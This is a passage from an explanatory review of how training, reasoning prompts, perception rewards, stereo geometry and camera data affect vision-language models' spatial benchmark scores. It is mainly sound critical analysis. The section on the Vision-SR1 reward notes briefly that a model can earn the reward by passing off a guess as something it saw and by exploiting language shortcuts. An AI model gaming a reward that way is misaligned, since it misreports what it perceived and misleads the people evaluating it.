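The average gains depend heavily on MindCube, whose training questions were part of the training data but don't overlap with its test questions. Without MindCube, Qwen3-VL-8B's average gain shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.3, and InternVL3-8B's from 15.8 to 11.7. GPT-5 would then be slightly ahead of the trained InternVL3-8B, at 59.2 to 58.0. On the last three tests in the table, Qwen3-VL-8B did worse after training than before.

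More data also helps less and less. The supplement to *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* gives InternVL3-8B's scores as the training set grew:

| Training examples | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube-Tiny | ViewSpatial | SITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 28.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | 42.1 |
| 1 million | 56.3 | 36.0 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| 3 million | 64.4 | 41.9 | 81.1 | 56.2 | 46.7 |
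| 5 million | 65.9 | 40.8 | 81.7 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| 8 million | 68.7 | 43.3 | 85.6 | 54.6 | 47.7 |

On MMSI-Bench, the last five million examples added 1.4 points, and people are still 54 points ahead. Cai and colleagues agree that data alone is unlikely to produce human-level spatial ability. The gain on ViewSpatial is either about 3 points or about 16, because the untrained model's score is 52.0 here and 38.7 in the main comparison.

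The training lowered InternVL3-8B's score from 92.1 to 84.9 on questions about documents and from 55.6 to 49.4 on the college subjects of MMMU. But it raised the model's score from 57.1 to 71.2 on V*, a test of fine visual detail.

### How much of the gain depends on pictures?

The best evidence comes from a control experiment in the same supplement. The researchers trained InternVL3-8B on a tenth of the data, once with the pictures and once with only the text. The last column shows the gain from text-only training divided by the gain from training with pictures.

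| Test | Before | Trained on text only | Trained with pictures | Share of gain from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 43% |
| ViewSpatial | 38.6 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 40% |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 38.5 | 42.4 | 53.8 | 25% |
| SITE | 41.1 | 42.5 | 47.7 | 21% |
| MindCube-Tiny | 41.5 | 44.2 | 56.9 | 18% |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 2% |

Most of the improvement therefore depended on the pictures, but about two fifths of the gain on VSI-Bench and ViewSpatial could have come from the text. The gain on MMSI-Bench is the most convincing, because researchers wrote its questions by hand and text-only training hardly improved scores on it.

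The no-image test gave a similar result for the fully trained model. On MindCube-Tiny, where guessing scores 33%, the model scored 85.6% with the photographs and 52.5% without them, so the photographs contributed 33 points. But the trained model did better without photographs than the original model had done with them (41.5%), which means it had learned a good deal about MindCube's usual answers.

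An older model, trained only on MindCube's questions and answers, learned little beyond the patterns in the test. It scored 51.7% with the photographs and 50.7% without them. When a question counted only if the model answered it correctly under every order of the options, its score fell to 23.1%, while SenseNova-SI's fell only to 75.6%.

### Do the gains transfer?

Training on one kind of spatial question can make a model worse at another. After training only on VSI-590K, a dataset of questions in the style of VSI-Bench, InternVL3-8B scored 64.0 on VSI-Bench, but its MindCube score fell from 41.5 to 26.7, below chance. Training on questions about changes of viewpoint raised scores on mental reconstruction by 46% relative to the starting score, whereas training on questions about spatial relations lowered them by 62%.

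SenseNova-SI also improved at controlling a simulated robot arm without any training for it. With the standard instructions, its success rate rose from 10.4% to 16.6%, and with clearer names for the objects from 20.8% to 33.3%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 48 tasks, so the first gain would be only three tasks. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, succeeded in 37.5% and 45.8% of tasks, respectively.

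Gains from training can also fail to transfer to a new answer format. Wasi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 560 of SpatiaLab's questions and tested it on the rest. The model's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 25.6% to 36.6%, but its free-text accuracy rose only from 34.4% to 35.5%. On questions about size and scale, it gained 17 points in multiple choice and lost 4 in free text. They suspect the training taught the model to choose between options.

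Even the multiple-choice gain is doubtful. In the study's main results, the same model scores 41.4% on multiple choice without extra training, which is higher than its score here after training. Its starting score here, 25.6%, is what guessing would give, so the set-up of this experiment may have lowered the model's score. Some of the 11-point gain may come from overcoming that problem.

### Specialised models and general ones

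Before SenseNova-SI, models with spatial training had little or no advantage over good general models of similar size. Across the eight tests in the first table, Cai and colleagues report averages of 41.8 for SpaceR-7B, 45.1 for Cambrian-S-7B and 50.8 for VST-7B, compared with 50.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no special spatial training. Cambrian-S-7B does very well on VSI-Bench (62.9) but scores 37.9 on BLINK, about the same as guessing.

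The model trained only on MindCube's questions averages 22.0 and scores 1.7% on MMSI-Bench, where guessing gives 25%. A model that merely lacked spatial ability would still score about 25%, so this one has probably stopped giving answers in the form that other tests require.

SenseNova-SI's average of 61.5 is much better, but Gemini 3 Pro, a general model from November 2025, averages 63.8. A later version of SenseNova-SI was among the specialised models that did about as well as guessing on SpaceCast-Bench. Broad training may have improved its scores on many existing tests without giving it a method that works on any new question about a room.

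### Does it help to reason in writing?

Written reasoning gives a model more steps in which to compare positions or rotate a layout. But if the model misjudges a position, every later step builds on that error. Wasi and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step brought little benefit on SpatiaLab and often lowered accuracy. Only orientation improved consistently. Asking the models to review and correct their reasoning helped modestly on multiple-choice questions, especially those about geometry and depth, but not on free-text answers.

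Models that have trained to reason are a separate case. Wasi and colleagues write that such models consistently beat their ordinary versions, but their own results are mixed:

| Model | Multiple choice, ordinary → reasoning | Free text, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.5% → 43.4% | 27.4% → 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% → 52.9% | 30.9% → 32.8% |

They also built a multi-agent system on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Separate agents outlined the objects, listed their attributes, mapped the relations between them and tracked changes, and the system combined the results into one description. In free text, accuracy rose 36 points on orientation but fell 24 on depth and occlusion and 12 on navigation. These changes are all multiples of four points, which suggests about 25 questions per category, so the loss on navigation would be only three questions.

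Cai and colleagues tried to teach written reasoning directly by training InternVL3-8B on roughly 100,000 questions about direction, with three kinds of worked example. GPT-5 wrote the first kind. In the second, the model writes a coarse text map of the room, then reasons from it. In the third, it builds a more precise map one video frame at a time.

| Training | Words or pieces of words per answer | VSI-Bench |
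|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 42.1 |
| Answers only | 3 | 40.6 |
| Reasoning written by GPT-5 | 1,176 | 26.5 |
| Coarse map | 3,941 | 17.0 |
| Precise map, frame by frame | 2,535 | 31.8 |

The paper describes the effect as a limited gain, apparently only on the direction questions. On these figures, every kind of written reasoning did worse than training on answers alone. Cai and colleagues observed that long spatial reasoning tends to contradict itself. They trained another version on a mixture of answers alone and worked examples. It scored 49.2, and reinforcement learning then lowered the score to 43.1.

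These results cover 2025 models, most of them small, and don't show that reasoning is useless for spatial questions. In the rendered corridor of *Why Far Looks Up*, for example, reasoning corrected most of GPT-5.2's errors on the pictures where height was misleading. GPT-5.2 could evidently get enough from the picture to correct its first impression, but a small model that misreads the layout lacks the information to do so.

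### Rewarding a useful description

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a VLM only for the right answer, so a correct guess from the question's wording gets the same reward as an answer based on the photograph. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added a second reward for visual perception.

The model first gets the picture and the question, and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. Then the same model gets the question and the description without the picture. If it answers correctly again, the description must have been sufficient, and it earns the visual reward:

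r = 1 if the answer from the description alone is right, otherwise 0

Training compares each attempt with the others. With μ as the average reward, σ as the standard deviation and ε as a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the advantage of an attempt is

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

If two of eight attempts earn the reward, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the successful attempts have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. The answer and the description have separate advantages, which count equally.

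Li and colleagues trained on 47,000 examples, and trained a comparison model on the same examples with only the answer reward. These are the results on two spatial tests:

| Model | Test | Before | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMSI-Bench | 24.0% | 21.9% | 27.7% |
| | OmniSpatial | 27.3% | 31.1% | 44.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | MMSI-Bench | 28.2% | 27.7% | 28.0% |
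| | OmniSpatial | 40.3% | 40.4% | 42.7% |

Only one of the four gains is large. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's starting score on OmniSpatial is close to chance, so part of its gain could come from learning to answer in the expected form. However, the comparison model was trained on the same examples and gained much less. On MMSI-Bench, all the scores remain near the 25% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues test whether the model relies less on words by counting how often it gives a right answer after an insufficient description. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they report that the visual reward lowered this rate from 10.1% to 9.8% on average over seven tests. But the plain average of the seven figures is 8.7% both with and without the reward. On RealWorldQA, which has spatial questions about photographs, the rate rose from 10.8% to 13.4%. The higher scores are therefore better supported than the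 claim that the model takes fewer shortcuts.

The reward depends on whether the description leads to the right answer, not on whether it matches the picture. If a model guesses that the mug is on the table and describes this as something it saw, it gets the full reward when the guess is right. Li and colleagues themselves warn that gains from reinforcement learning can come from better use of language shortcuts.

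### Supplying the geometry

A single photograph doesn't fix the distance to an object, but two photographs from cameras a known distance apart do. The object appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and the shift, called disparity, is larger for near things. With focal length f in pixels, distance B between the cameras and disparity d in pixels, the depth is

Z = fB / d

If two cameras are 10 centimetres apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cup 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels between their images, and a cup 4 metres away shifts by 25 pixels.

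In *StereoVLM*, Xu (2026) trained a VLM on stereo pairs. The model learned to match points between the two pictures, then estimate disparity, convert disparity into depth, and finally answer spatial questions. Learning disparity worked much better in unfamiliar places than learning depth directly. The 8-billion-parameter version estimates 95% of depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true value on Stereo3D-Bench, a test Xu built for the model.

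Xu also changed the model's input to find out where the benefit came from. The results indicate that the model needs valid geometry between the two views, and that extra picture vectors or general knowledge can't fully explain its scores. Most of the training results lack this kind of check, but this one covers only Xu's own test. On five other spatial benchmarks, the geometric training raised scores by an average of 3.54 points, which is useful but small next to the gap between models and people.

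A model can ignore the geometric information it is given. *Render to Reason* (2026) argues that ordinary question-and-answer training does little to make a model use added geometry, because the usual picture vectors already contain enough cues to answer many questions. *GeoReader* (2026) describes two common ways to add geometry: feeding the model the output of a program that reconstructs scenes, or training the model's own vectors to resemble that output. It concludes that with either method, the role of geometry in the answers remains uncertain.

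The evidence is also mixed on which part of the model to change. *GeoWorld-VLM* (2026) reports consistent gains on spatial tests from retraining the vision encoder and connector, with video-generating models as teachers and the backbone frozen. But on Sophon's coloured points, training the encoder had almost no effect and training the backbone helped a lot. The two findings are compatible if the encoder gives the backbone enough information for flat patterns but too little for depth and changing viewpoints.

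Giving models correct measurements helps even without training. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), models had to reconstruct the layout of a room from two views. Adding the objects' true depths in metres to the prompt improved measurement accuracy for all four models tested, by 18.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting the models revise their layouts made almost no difference, even when they could look at a rendering of each one.

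### Prompts, cameras and training on the same task

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests several remedies on a single task. Each of the task's 1,000 questions shows four computer-rendered views of a room. One view shows the room after a change, such as a moved chair or a removed basketball, and the model has to find that view. An object can also be missing from an unchanged view because it is out of frame, so spotting a visual difference isn't enough.

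People were right 83.3% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six models, was right 39.7% of the time. The other five scored between 14% and 24%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often chose the misleading views. When two objects had swapped places, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92%, close to people's 97%, but it found only 7% of rotated objects, while people found 76%.

Cao and colleagues then tried to help GPT-6 Astra on 100 selected questions. "Supported" answers are right and come with a valid explanation.

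| Help given | Right | Right and supported |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 24% | 12% |
| Instructions for comparing the views | 40% | 23% |
| The same, plus describing the room first | 37% | 29% |
| A list of the six kinds of change | 44% | 32% |
| Instructions and list | 48% | 34% |
| Tools for 3D reconstruction | 47% | 34% |
| Instructions and the true camera data | 61% | 48% |

The gains over the first row are probably overstated. The researchers chose 100 questions, 76 of which the model had originally missed, and it would probably get some of those right on a second try without help. Its accuracy on the full test suggests a score of about 54% for the same mix of changes. The comparison between the instructions with and without camera data is fairer, because both are new runs. Telling the model where each camera stood raised accuracy by 21 points. Ten of the 21 extra correct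 answers were about moved objects, where accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, because the camera data let the model separate a chair's real movement from the apparent movement caused by a new viewpoint. Accuracy on mirrored rooms stayed at 40%.

Training on the task nearly doubled the accuracy of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was trained on 700 questions and tested on 201 about rooms it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when it was trained on answers alone, and to 41.8% when the examples also explained what had changed and which views showed it. With explanations, accuracy on rotated objects reached 58%, but accuracy on changes of detail, such as a new colour, fell from 20% to 15%.

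A simple visual shortcut can't explain this. Programs that choose the most unusual-looking view were right 17% to 22% of the time, so a model that learned to avoid that view and guess among the others would score at most 28%. The vision encoder and connector stayed frozen, so the backbone must have learned to use information that the pictures' vectors already contained, much as on Sophon.

The trained models are still unreliable. When Cao and colleagues showed the four views in four different orders, the model trained with explanations answered correctly in all four orders on only 11.9% of the questions, and the model trained on answers alone did so on 3.0%. The test rooms came from the same rendering programs and used the same six kinds of change as the training rooms, and they did not test the trained models on photographs.
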